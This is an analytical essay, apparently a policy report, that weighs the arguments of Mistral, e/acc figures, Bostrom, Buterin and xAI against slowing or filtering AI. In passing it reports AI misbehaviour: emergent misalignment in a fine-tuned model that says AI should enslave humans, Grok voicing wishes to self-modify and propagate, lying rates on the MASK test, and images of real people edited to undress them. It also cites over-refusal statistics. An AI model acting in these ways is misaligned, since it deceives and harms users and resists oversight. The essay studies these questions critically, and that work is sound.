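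Mensch opposes legal duties triggered by a model's size or ability. He called the AI Act too focused on technology, but also "in a workable state" (Bertuzzi, 2025). He also opposes slowing AI development. In September 2026 he called the American safety debate "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors", and Mistral had no plans to slow its own work (Constantin, 2026).

His 2023 ideal of a model that can answer any prompt goes further than the principle that application makers are responsible for safety. Taken literally, the ideal rules out removing dangerous material from the training data, because an application maker can't restore knowledge the model never learned. It also rules out refusals that the application maker can't switch off. The principle allows both measures. For example, a developer could leave instructions for making a virus more dangerous out of the training data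 and still let each customer decide how its chatbot handles violence or medical advice.

Mensch's view of military customers is more compatible with regulation than his slogans suggest. He told the inquiry that Mistral claims no say over how the French armed forces use its products, because the army has democratic legitimacy that a company lacks. Mistral's duty is to explain how reliable the tools are. But a parliament also has democratic legitimacy when it places duties on model developers. On his own reasoning, Mensch can object that such a law is costly or badly designed, but he can't claim that the decision belongs to Mistral.

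### Where the comparison with a programming language fails

The comparison works when the harm depends on the product. A model that sometimes invents facts may be harmless in a game but dangerous in a hospital, and the hospital's supplier knows who will use it and what a mistake could do. Added safeguards can also greatly change what users receive. MLCommons' *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)* gives the moderated model an overall safety rating of "Very Good" on a French-language benchmark. The *Multimodal Red Teaming Report* (2025) from the security company Enkrypt AI rates two other Mistral models as very high risk for weapons and child-abuse content. The tests differed, so comparing the ratings can't show how much the moderation contributed.

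The comparison with a programming language is weaker when the model supplies the skill, because it leaves out how much of the work a model can do for its user. LeCun's comparison with the printing press has the same problem. Mensch himself told the inquiry that Mistral's engineers no longer write code and instead describe what they want to AI agents. In September he said that agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect", so he thinks companies need systems to contain them, which programming languages don't require.

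It also matters whether the application maker and the user are different parties. A bank that deploys a chatbot can block a request for malware. But a criminal who downloads the weights is both application maker and user, so a duty to add filters falls on someone who doesn't want them. The law can still punish the criminal, as Mensch proposes, but only if the police can identify and reach them.

### Mistral's reply on marginal risk

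Mistral can reply that its models add little to what people can already do, so their marginal risk is small. Mensch came close to this argument when the inquiry asked him about Mythos. He accused an American competitor of "marketing of fear" and said that the ability to find and exploit software flaws had been rising predictably at every company at once. He said that another American company and some Chinese developers had models that did the same, and that Mistral's could find all the vulnerabilities credited to Mythos.

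Chinese open-weight models, which people can already download, support Mensch's argument better than American hosted models do, because the developer of a hosted model can cut attackers off. Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's new model* (2026) reports that Mistral expected Large 4 to be the strongest open-weight model outside China, so some Chinese models may be at least as capable.

A controlled test could count against him. Researchers could give people of similar skill either Large 4 or the best model that was downloadable before it, and compare how many steps of a simulated attack each group completed. A clear advantage for the Large 4 group would show that the release had added to the risk, as would a real attack that investigators traced to an ability earlier open models lacked. Whether Mistral's models find the flaws credited to Mythos is weaker evidence either way, because its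 strength depends on whether they work unaided or after someone has pointed to the right part of the code.

Small increases in risk can add up to a large one if each developer compares its model only with the last one released. Also, if Mistral's next generation is well ahead of everything else people can download, the company will no longer be able to argue that attackers could have used another model. Mensch expects that generation to close the gap with the American labs "very significantly".

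## The effective accelerationist case: delay costs lives

Zuckerberg objects to delay because American labs could lose their lead, whereas effective accelerationists object to delay in any country because they think people die as a result.

The movement began on Twitter in May 2022, when an anonymous user called Beff Jezos announced it. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, reports that some users liked the idea, several asked what "e/acc" meant, and the political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism was now just a buzzword. Beff Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, the founder and chief executive of Extropic, which designs computer chips.

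Marc Andreessen brought similar ideas to a larger audience in 2023. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, reports that Andreessen wrote his June essay because he thought a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. In that essay, Andreessen (2023) argued that people own and control AI, as they do any other technology, and that AI has no goals of its own because it is not alive. His October manifesto was broader and put Beff Jezos first in a list of "patron saints".

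These texts make three arguments for speed, based on physics, markets, and the number of people who die during a delay. The arguments don't all support the same conclusions, and the one from physics conflicts with the one about deaths.

### The argument from thermodynamics

Writing as Beff Jezos in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon starts from "dissipative adaptation", an idea from the physicist Jeremy England. When energy flows through matter, the matter can rearrange itself so that it absorbs more energy and gives off more heat. Verdon infers that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more and more usable energy. Living things do this by reproducing, and intelligence helps them find new resources. States and companies capture energy on a larger scale, as "meta-organisms" made of many people. He concludes that people should speed the process up and follow the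 "will of the universe".

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay that examines the physics, places this supposed principle at the core of e/acc. Verdon derives it from results in statistical physics, one of which is Crooks's theorem. In a simple form, the theorem states that

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(σ/k)

where σ is the entropy a process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that produces a lot of entropy is therefore very unlikely to run backwards, which is why broken eggs don't reassemble themselves. But the theorem compares a process with its own reversal. It doesn't show that a future with superintelligence is likelier than one in which people develop AI slowly, because that also depends on how fast each could come about and what stands in the way. Nor does releasing energy quickly take any intelligence, as a forest fire shows.

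Even if the physics were right, it wouldn't establish what anyone should do. A reader commenting on the *Notes* imagines a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe "wills" that her body's nutrients return to the soil. Accelerationists would surely reject that reasoning, so they must have some other way of deciding which natural tendencies to help. Verdon's account also makes it hard to object to regulation as unnatural. If states are meta-organisms that evolved through the same process as companies, a state that slows AI down is as much a product of that process as a company that speeds AI up.

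The thermodynamic argument also gives little reason to protect humans. Beff Jezos writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and he expects intelligence to move into machines so that it can spread to the stars. He dismisses the worry that those machines might be unconscious, arguing that conscious ones would outcompete them, but he doesn't show why consciousness would help a machine capture energy. If machines replaced humanity and kept growing, that would be a success by this argument, but the worst possible failure for anyone who wants faster AI to save human lives.

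In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) sides with humanity on this question. He says the "techno-capital machine" works for people and calls humanity the apex predator. He could therefore drop the thermodynamic argument with little harm to his case.

### Markets as a way to correct mistakes

Verdon and Andreessen both describe the market as a form of intelligence. Andreessen follows the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people and that no central planner can collect it. A company that misjudges what people want loses customers and has to change or close.

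Verdon adds that regulators work with models too simple for the society they are trying to steer, and that a mistake at the top of a hierarchy spreads to everything below it. He also draws on the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more among its members. He concludes that society should let many people try many things, and that heavy regulation reduces this variety.

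This is a good argument about ordinary faults. If a chatbot invents court cases, lawyers will stop paying for it, and a competitor can win them over by making fewer mistakes, without any regulator having to foresee the problem.

The argument from Fisher's theorem stops working if one company's failure could kill everyone. Selection improves a population because the failures die out while others survive and reproduce. After such a failure, no survivors would be left to learn from it, and having more companies experiment would only make one more likely. Markets also correct harms to customers much better than harms to strangers, which was the weakness in Mensch's "second order pressure".

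Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its value, while the other 98% goes to the rest of society. He presents this as proof that innovation is philanthropic. But it also means that companies will neglect many useful technologies. At 2%, a company would lose 80% of what it spent on an invention worth ten times that amount to society. Companies are especially likely to neglect protection against rare disasters, because most of the people it protects never pay for it.

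Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a similar objection from within the pro-technology camp. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) argues that some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others, and that people have to choose the right ones deliberately because maximising profit won't automatically lead to them.

### The cost of a year's delay

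Andreessen's third and simplest argument is that slowing AI down leads to deaths that AI could have prevented, including those from car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. His use of the word "murder" adds little, since an official who delays a dangerous technology means to prevent deaths rather than to kill. The serious point is that people who die for lack of a cure count as much as people who die in an accident, even though nobody can name them in advance, so a regulator who counts only accidents will be too cautious.

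The same accounting has to include the people AI might kill, as Fortune (2023) pointed out when the manifesto appeared. An illustration shows how the two sides compare. About 62 million people die each year out of 8.2 billion. Suppose AI would prevent a fraction *f* of these deaths, and suppose a year's delay would lower the probability that AI kills everyone by Δ. Counting only people now alive, and counting each life equally, the delay saves more lives than it costs when

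Δ > *f* × 62 million / 8.2 billion

If AI would end all deaths, *f* is 1 and the delay has to cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent a tenth of them, about 0.075 points is enough. The threshold grows roughly in proportion to the length of the delay, at least for short ones:

| Length of delay | Required cut in extinction risk if AI would end all deaths | Required cut if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths |
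|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.06 percentage points | 0.006 percentage points |
| One year | 0.75 percentage points | 0.075 percentage points |
| Four years | 3 percentage points | 0.3 percentage points |

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends heavily on how dangerous AI is to begin with. If the total risk of extinction is below 0.75%, no year-long delay can be worthwhile when *f* is 1, because there isn't enough risk to remove. If the total risk is 10%, the delay only has to remove about a thirteenth of it.

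Counting years of life instead of deaths would lower the threshold, because most people who die in a given year are old. If AI gave them ten more years on average, and extinction took 40 years from the average person, the threshold would fall from 0.75 points to about 0.19. A pause may also delay fewer cures than the calculation assumes, which would lower it further. Fortune asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and a pause on training larger general models would leave existing models and specialised medical tools in use. Accelerationists can answer that the next general model may be the one that finds the cures. That is a good reply if research is the main source of delay, but a weaker one if patients are mostly waiting for clinical trials.

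A delay could also increase the risk, for instance by moving the work to a less careful developer. Δ would then be negative, and there would be no safety gain to offset the deaths caused by the delay. So the real dispute is about whether a particular pause makes AI safer, and by how much, which the death toll alone can't settle.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced many people to the dangers of superintelligence, gives a fuller version of the argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, so doing without superintelligence isn't safe either.

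He begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and that with it medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

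which is true for any risk below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

These figures sound like a strong case for speed, but most proposals for a pause don't ask people to give up superintelligence forever. When Bostrom lets people wait while safety research continues, much lower risks are enough to justify a delay. His formula for the best waiting time is

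*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk of catastrophe today, *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the results. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the wait is more than nine years. Very slow safety research can favour an early launch, because people would die waiting for an improvement that hardly comes.

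The shorter waits are probably too short, because the model overestimates how many people will die in the near future. It converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, more than three times the actual death rate of about 0.75%. Using the actual rate in the formula lengthens the first wait from eight months to about 11 years. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the correct wait is somewhat shorter than 11 years, but still years rather than months.

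Bostrom also thinks a pause would do the most good just after a dangerous system has been built. He expects safety research to advance fastest then, because researchers can study the system itself and use it to help them. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark drew the same lesson in his newsletter, writing that slowing down might make sense at the very end, though it is risky (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*).

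Much of the risk comes from how governments might carry out a pause. They might exempt military projects, drive research into secret programmes or build a system of control that outlasts its purpose. Better chips and algorithms could also accumulate during the pause and make AI progress jump more suddenly afterwards. Bostrom would rather the leading company used its lead to take extra precautions, because that kind of pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he says the lead is now only a few months. He does not endorse any particular policy.

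Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, calls the paper an argument for accelerationism and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that an AI catastrophe could kill him before he is 65. Someone with that fear has reason to oppose a faster launch even on purely selfish grounds.

### Counting people who don't exist yet

The calculations so far leave out everyone who would be born if humanity survived. Extinction would prevent all those lives, while a year's delay would barely affect most of them. If 100 times as many people would live in the future as are alive today, and their lives count equally, the reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay falls from 0.75 percentage points to about 0.0075, or roughly one chance in 13,000. With even more future people, almost any reduction in the risk would be worth a year's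 delay.

Bostrom sets this view aside in his 2026 paper. In a footnote, he says his 2003 work showed that, if future people count, even very long delays can be best when they reduce the risk of extinction. Some philosophers reply that nobody is harmed by never being born, in which case the original threshold stands.

Andreessen can't easily give that reply. His manifesto calls the planet "dramatically underpopulated" and looks forward to 50 billion people or more, who will then settle other planets. If those 50 billion lives have value, adding them once to the calculation lowers the threshold to about 0.1 points, even if AI would end all deaths. The same argument applies to Verdon, who hopes for a civilisation among the stars. Caring more about such a future should make both writers more willing to wait to protect it.

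Accelerationists could still oppose a pause by arguing that it wouldn't reduce the risk, or that stagnation endangers the future too. Andreessen says that societies that stop growing eventually collapse. But a one-year delay is far from stagnation, so the stagnation argument works better against a permanent halt.

### Defensive accelerationism

Buterin's alternative is d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for "defensive", "decentralization" or "differential". He agrees with Andreessen that technology has greatly benefited people and that even a decade of delay is very harmful. He notes that the world wars are visible on a chart of life expectancy, but that the gains from a century of better food, sanitation and medicine outweigh them.

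Buterin disagrees with accelerationists about direction. He describes their picture as danger behind and utopia ahead, whereas he sees danger behind and several paths ahead, some good and some bad. He would speed up technologies that protect people, in areas such as biology, computer security and the spread of information. He considers AI different enough from other technologies to deserve unique care. Cleaner indoor air, a simple example of what d/acc favours, makes a pandemic harder to start, whoever tries to start one, and helps no attacker.

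Buterin also worries about who would control a restricted technology. He ran polls on three platforms asking whether people would prefer a dangerous technology to be monopolised or delayed by ten years. Respondents overwhelmingly chose delay, whichever monopolist he named. His followers are not a random sample, but the result suggests that people who distrust central power may accept a long delay if the alternative is a monopoly.

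His essay appealed to both sides. Andreessen and campaigners against AI risk both shared it, according to 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity that interviewed him about it. The interview advertised a start-up programme for defensive technologies, which pays founders' living costs for 12 weeks and can then invest $250,000 in their companies.

Buterin and Verdon debated their views on a podcast that a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm, aired on 25 March 2026. *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) summarised e/acc as the view that progress is the only path forward, and d/acc as the view that people should accelerate carefully or risk losing control. The two men discussed thermodynamics, open hardware and whether anyone could slow AI down.

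According to Coinlive, Buterin isn't opposed to artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that matches people at most tasks), but he thinks it would be safer if it arrived in eight years than in four. He said a four-year delay would be worthwhile but a 400-year delay would be unacceptable. He doubted that humanity could choose the slower path.

The delay calculation explains why someone might accept a four-year delay but reject a 400-year one. If AI would end all deaths, a four-year delay would lead to about 250 million deaths, so it would have to cut the risk of extinction by about three percentage points to be justified. That is a large reduction, but possible if the risk is high. Over 400 years, everyone now alive would die anyway, so only the interests of future people could justify the delay.

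Buterin doesn't want a trusted lab to control the timing. In late 2026, he criticised "Plan C", a proposal for safety-minded companies to gain a lead and then press for a worldwide halt. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports his fear that such a race would centralise decisions and increase mistrust. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he instead proposes open access to models, defences spread among many institutions, cryptographic checks and international oversight. A d/acc supporter can therefore agree with Zuckerberg about concentrated power and still accept a delay that Zuckerberg would oppose.

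### What e/acc rules out and what it can accept

Taken literally, the founding texts rule out any pause that governments or companies impose on the whole industry. The *Notes* say that e/acc aims to help the growth of intelligence accelerate "rather than attempt to decelerate it", and a pause would deliberately slow that growth. A fixed cap on the computing power that developers may use would slow it too, and would conflict with Andreessen's wish for intelligence and energy to increase each other without limit.

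Andreessen also rejects the precautionary principle, which in its strict form forbids an activity until someone has shown it is safe. He calls the principle "deeply immoral" and blames it for holding back nuclear power. He is right that the strict form doesn't account for the harm inaction can do. A milder version merely allows governments to act against a serious danger before they have proof of it. They can still weigh the deaths a restriction might prevent against the deaths it might cause.

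Licensing is a less clear case. E/acc supporters could tolerate a licence that any competent company could get in a week, since it would slow development very little, but they would have to reject one that required proof of safety, since that would amount to the strict precautionary principle. In his June essay, Andreessen also objects that established companies will use regulation to keep out competitors. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*, reports that Andreessen wants AI companies to be free to build as fast as they can, but without government protection from competition.

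The market argument is compatible with more safeguards than this list suggests. A company can delay its own model, because the people closest to the product are making the decision. A law that makes developers pay for the damage they cause also works through prices, because it makes dangerous models more expensive to sell. Such a law couldn't fully price in the risk of extinction, since no company could pay the damages and nobody would be left to sue.

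Effective accelerationists have no reason to reject work that makes AI more reliable, because customers want reliable AI. They can also accept security against theft. Andreessen has particular reason to, because he wants the United States and its allies to stay technologically strong. In his June essay he goes further and urges governments to work with companies on using AI to defend society against misuse. Effective accelerationists are less receptive to filters and refusals. The manifesto lists "trust and safety" among the names of a campaign against technology, and Andreessen, like Musk, has warned about AI censorship. But the argument that delay costs lives doesn't count against a filter that takes a second to run, because such a filter doesn't delay a cure.

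The cost-of-delay argument does not by itself rule out any of these measures, because someone who wants speed only to save lives has to accept a pause whenever pausing would save more lives.

Accelerationism can also support going more slowly. Rao (2026) sums up this case in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Nuclear power, Andreessen's favourite example, supports it. The industry lost public support after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, so a supporter of nuclear power in the 1970s had good reason to want safer reactors, even if they took longer to build. Similarly, an AI disaster could provoke restrictions that last much longer than the pause that would have prevented it.

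### Who holds the view, and whether it has faded

Few people who run leading AI labs call themselves effective accelerationists. Verdon's company makes chips, and Andreessen is an investor. Zuckerberg and Mensch both oppose slowing down, but they base their arguments on competition, concentrated power and the burden of rules, without relying on Verdon's physics.

The movement has had more influence on investors and politicians. Andreessen's firm has invested in Mistral and xAI, and its partners have spent heavily on lobbying and election campaigns. When the manifesto appeared in October 2023, Axios reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was listening to Andreessen, who was about to speak at Schumer's AI forum.

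By late 2026, e/acc had arguably faded. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had called for pacing in September, and Rao was defending the same policy in the name of accelerationism. Even Andreessen's firm had given Buterin's more cautious version equal billing in the March debate.

The rival reading is that the movement no longer needs its name because its main conclusion has spread. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety, which required developers of the most powerful models to share their test results with the government. Häggström now applies the word "accelerationism" to papers by Bostrom and by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, neither of whom belongs to the movement.

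Both readings are partly right, because they concern different parts of e/acc. Few people who build frontier models have visibly adopted its thermodynamic philosophy. The claim that delay has victims has spread much further, but people who accept it can still favour a pause. For example, Amodei, whom Häggström calls an accelerationist, asked for pacing.

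## xAI's case: safety filters as censorship

Musk was one of the AI executives who called for pacing in September 2026, and he has warned for years that AI could destroy humanity. He disagrees with other developers about what they teach models to say. He thinks a model trained to give approved answers learns to deceive, and that a deceptive superintelligence is the real danger. If he is right, some of what other companies call safety work makes a catastrophe more likely.

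### From TruthGPT to Grok

Musk made this argument in a Fox News interview in April 2023. He worried that ChatGPT "is being trained to be politically correct", according to an Associated Press report carried by Udayavani, and Gizmodo reports that he accused OpenAI of "training the AI to lie". He planned to build a rival called TruthGPT. He thought it would be safe because an AI that wants to understand the universe is unlikely to wipe out humans, since "we are an interesting part of the universe", as quoted in Inquirer's *Elon Musk says he will start ‘TruthGPT’ AI*. ForkLog's *Elon Musk unveils a truth-seeking alternative to ChatGPT* reports that he compared this to people's efforts to protect chimpanzees.

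In the same interview, Musk called himself a "big fan" of regulating AI, which he considers more dangerous than cars or rockets. Andreessen also dislikes AI censorship but does not share Musk's fear of AI, so of the two, only Musk connects censorship to extinction.

He repeated the argument at a conference in May 2024, saying that AI "should not be taught to lie" even when the truth is politically incorrect, according to Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024). He often cites the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the ship's computer kills the crew after its makers order it to hide the mission's purpose. In its June 2026 safety framework, xAI (2026) still describes its mission as understanding the universe through "maximally truth-seeking and helpful AI".

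### Whether approved answers teach a model to deceive

Musk's worry has some experimental support, because training can change much more than the behaviour it targets. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave alarming answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about a fifth of the time, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans. Training a model to state things it has reason to think false might similarly affect its other behaviour. But Betley's examples taught the model to harm its user, which is much more extreme than teaching it to answer cautiously about immigration.

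Refusing a request is different from lying. A chatbot that says it won't help has told the user nothing false. It would be deceiving the user if it pretended not to know the answer, or passed off a deliberately poor answer as its best. xAI accepts this distinction in practice. In its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), xAI lists many kinds of request that Grok refuses, but promises to "never silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models". A separate filter is even further from Musk's concern, since it can block an exchange without training the model to say anything.

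The claim that a truth-seeking AI would spare humanity is weaker. Scientists find mice interesting and experiment on them. Chimpanzees are endangered even though many people want to protect them, because other people want their forests. A curious superintelligence might keep a few thousand humans, or only records of them, and use the rest of the planet for something else. Honesty wouldn't protect people either, because an AI could truthfully announce a harmful plan and then carry it out.

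Musk can answer that curiosity gives an AI at least some reason to preserve people, whereas an arbitrary goal gives it none. That is an advantage, but developers would still have to instil curiosity reliably and ensure that nothing outweighed it, which is the alignment problem. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes a small test in which Grok was asked what it would do without duties or constraints. Grok expressed desires to modify itself, increase its own intelligence, propagate itself and explore the universe. Such answers are poor evidence of how a model would act, but these show plenty of curiosity and no particular attachment to people.

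### The owner's right to decide

Supporters of "uncensored" open models reach a similar conclusion by arguing from ownership. In *Uncensored Models* (2023), the software engineer Eric Hartford argued that a model running on his own computer should do what he asks, like anything else he owns. He added that most models reflect American and somewhat liberal values, that other cultures and political groups deserve their own models, and that refusals get in the way of legitimate work such as writing a novel with a murderer in it. Developers trained many open models of the time on collections of ChatGPT's answers, so Hartford deleted the refusals and moralising from those collections and trained models on the rest.

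Hartford thought people who wanted an aligned model should start with an unaligned one and add the alignment they chose. This is close to Mensch's ideal of a model that can answer any prompt, except that Hartford puts the owner in charge of alignment rather than the application maker, as Mensch does.

The ownership argument is broader than Musk's. It counts against any refusal the owner can't switch off, including a refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent, whether the refusal is open or disguised. But owning a machine doesn't entitle anyone to use it against other people, and the owner of a downloaded model is sometimes the person the refusal is meant to stop. Ownership also doesn't create a right to knowledge the maker never put in. Someone who holds Hartford's view can therefore accept a model trained without certain virology papers, because leaving them out doesn't make the model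 refuse its owner's requests.

Nous Research, which makes open-weight models, built RefusalBench, a set of requests that models commonly decline. Models score higher the less they refuse. In the *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025), Nous's own Hermes 4 scored 57% in reasoning mode, against about 18% for GPT-4o. Nous reversed the scoring to reward refusals in a few categories, including harm to minors and suicide. So although Nous competes on answering what others won't, it still thinks some decisions shouldn't be left to the user.

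### Four practices that people call censorship

The lawyer Berin Szóka and the researcher Renée DiResta separate three claims that people make when they use the word: that someone is suppressing speech, that this breaks the law, and that it violates the values behind free speech. Musk and his allies "slide freely among all three", they write in DiResta and Szóka (2026), *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability*. It also helps to ask who is withholding what, because people apply the word to four quite different practices:

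- a state forbids speech;
- a company steers a model's political views;
- a company declines to produce adult or offensive content;
- a company withholds dangerous know-how.

Almost everyone would call a government ban on an opinion censorship. In the United States, the First Amendment restrains the government and leaves companies free to moderate. xAI has brought lawsuits on free-speech grounds. Musk's honesty argument supports objecting to a law that would force a model to state a falsehood or hide a fact, but not to a law that makes a company publish its safety tests, because that law adds to what the public knows.

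The argument is strongest against political steering. If a developer trains a model to give one party's answer to a disputed question and present it as neutral, the model misleads its users about the state of the evidence. Those users may number in the hundreds of millions, and few will notice.

Declining to write pornography or a racist joke misleads nobody. The case for letting adults read what they like is respectable, but it rests on their freedom to choose and is unrelated to deceptive superintelligence. It also doesn't cover content about someone who hasn't agreed to it. When Grok edited photographs of real people to undress them in the winter of 2025–26, Musk dismissed calls to restrict it as an effort to "suppress free speech". DiResta and Szóka point out that X's own rules already banned such images.

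The honesty argument doesn't apply to dangerous know-how, which matters most for catastrophic risk. An AI can investigate how viruses spread without telling everyone who asks how to make them spread faster, and it deceives no one if it admits it is holding something back. Musk's defenders might reply that a company with permission to withhold dangerous knowledge will gradually stretch "dangerous" to cover politics. That is a good reason to define the restricted topics narrowly and publish the list, as xAI itself does for biology.

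A commitment to truth-seeking rules out training a model to assert or imply what it has reason to think is false. Truth-seeking is compatible with other filters, though Musk may oppose those for other reasons.

### Evidence of over-refusal

Models do refuse harmless requests. Paul Röttger, who had criticised Mistral's silence about safety, also built an early test for excessive refusal. XSTest, which he and his colleagues published in its final form in 2024, contains 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a running Python program. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of these prompts outright when used with its original system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message.

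*OR-Bench* (Cui and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, comparing 32 models on 80,000 prompts that look harmful but aren't. The models that rejected more toxic prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. At least among those models, greater safety usually came with less usefulness.

Newer evidence from biology suggests that a better model can improve on both counts. The company LatchBio gave AI agents routine tasks adapted from published papers, and 46 tasks that looked like ordinary research but hid a hazard, for instance in a mislabelled file. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the disguised hazards and completed 64.8% of the routine tasks, and that no other model scored above 50% on both. LatchBio attributes the result mainly to the model's own intelligence, whereas some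 other models relied more on input filters. Scientists using the other systems therefore have grounds for complaint. Grok has a low rate of over-refusal, but it still went along with about two in five of the hidden hazards, so it hasn't solved the problem.

xAI goes on to say that it considers the risk from over-refusal "equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use", because doctors and outbreak monitors need these tools. Whether that is reasonable depends on how the company applies it to a single request. Let *p* be the probability that a request is malicious, *H* the harm from helping with a malicious one, and *B* the benefit lost by refusing a legitimate one. Refusing is better when

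*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

If helping an attacker does as much harm as refusing a scientist, the model should refuse only requests that are more likely than not to be malicious. If it does 1,000 times as much harm, the model should refuse whenever the probability of malice is above about 0.1%. Over-refusal can still do as much total harm as helping attackers, because legitimate requests vastly outnumber malicious ones. This is a reason to make filters more accurate, but it doesn't show that the model should give a request about enhancing a virus the benefit of the doubt.

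In computer security, xAI's own test undercuts the complaint, because Grok was more restrictive on it than rival models. On the test, HackerBench, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of requests that were harmful or dual-use (usable for attack or defence), while three models from OpenAI and Anthropic complied with between 22.8% and 35.7%. Two of those three refused none of the benign requests, and the third refused 1.1%. However, xAI chose what counts as dual-use, and other companies may deliberately allow some of those requests because defenders need them.

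### Evidence of political slant

Musk's complaint about political bias also has a basis. *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025) asked some 10,000 Americans to compare the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. Across about 180,000 comparisons, respondents saw nearly all of the models as leaning left. Many Democrats agreed with Republicans about this. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, respondents found the answers less slanted.

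The study measures perception, and a correct answer can seem slanted to someone who dislikes it, but agreement between the parties makes that less likely to be the whole explanation. The results are also awkward for Musk because respondents saw xAI's models as leaning left, and more strongly than Google's. His promise to seek the truth evidently didn't remove the slant, which may come from the training data or from the people who rate a model's answers.

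In November 2025, Anthropic measured political slant differently. It gave models 1,350 pairs of requests that asked for the same thing from opposite political sides, such as an essay for and an essay against a policy, and checked whether they made an equal effort on both. Grok 4 was even-handed 96% of the time, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's own best models scored within about two points of that. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 only 66%. Anthropic designed and graded the test, so its own high scores call for some caution. Still, the results suggest that developers can reduce political slant without giving up filters on weapons, since Anthropic's models scored well and have those filters. Llama 4's low score also shows that publishing a model's weights doesn't make it neutral.

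### What xAI's documents say it filters

xAI's safety documents describe a company that withholds dangerous knowledge as a matter of policy. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), from February of that year, covered only future models and promised an update within three months. xAI missed that date. In July it released Grok 4 without a safety report, as Fortune (2025) noted at the time, and the finished Risk Management Framework appeared on 20 August.

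In that document, xAI (2025) lists the steps towards a biological or chemical weapon that Grok must not substantially help with: planning an attack, getting round controls on supplies, obtaining or producing listed pathogens and chemicals, understanding how to change a pathogen's traits, and using certain laboratory methods. AI filters check conversations for these topics and return a short refusal. Vetted users, such as safety auditors and large business customers, may be exempt. Outside testers had found xAI's models less capable of cyberattacks than a human professional, so the company relied on its "basic refusal policy", under which Grok should decline requests that show clear criminal intent. It had no special filter for nuclear weapons and pointed instead to strict controls on nuclear material.

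| Version | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattacks | Numerical targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Filters on listed topics | Basic refusal policy | Answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries; lie in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on the MASK test |
| December 2025 | The same | The same | The same |
| June 2026 | Refusal training and filters, with nuclear and radiological topics added | Refusal training, moderation filters and monitoring | None in the published text |

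The target for honesty is lenient for a company whose founder fears deceptive AI. MASK checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressured to lie, and a model that did so 49% of the time would pass. Grok 4 did so in 43% of cases and Grok 4.20 in 27%. xAI excused the results of a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, arguing that few people would use it as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the framework makes no such exception and calls both targets "near-meaningless". Grok 4.6 lied in only 1.9% of cases, but the grading no longer counted obvious role-play as lying, so much of the improvement may come from the new scoring.

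The December version, in which xAI (2025) states that it complies with California's SB 53, kept the targets, but by June xAI had removed them. The evaluation group METR (2025) had identified xAI as one of two companies whose policies relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks. The company now promises to release a model only if it judges the remaining risk "acceptable". In August it reported that Grok 4.6 scored below the framework's safety thresholds on dual-use knowledge, but outsiders can't check this because the published framework contains no figures.

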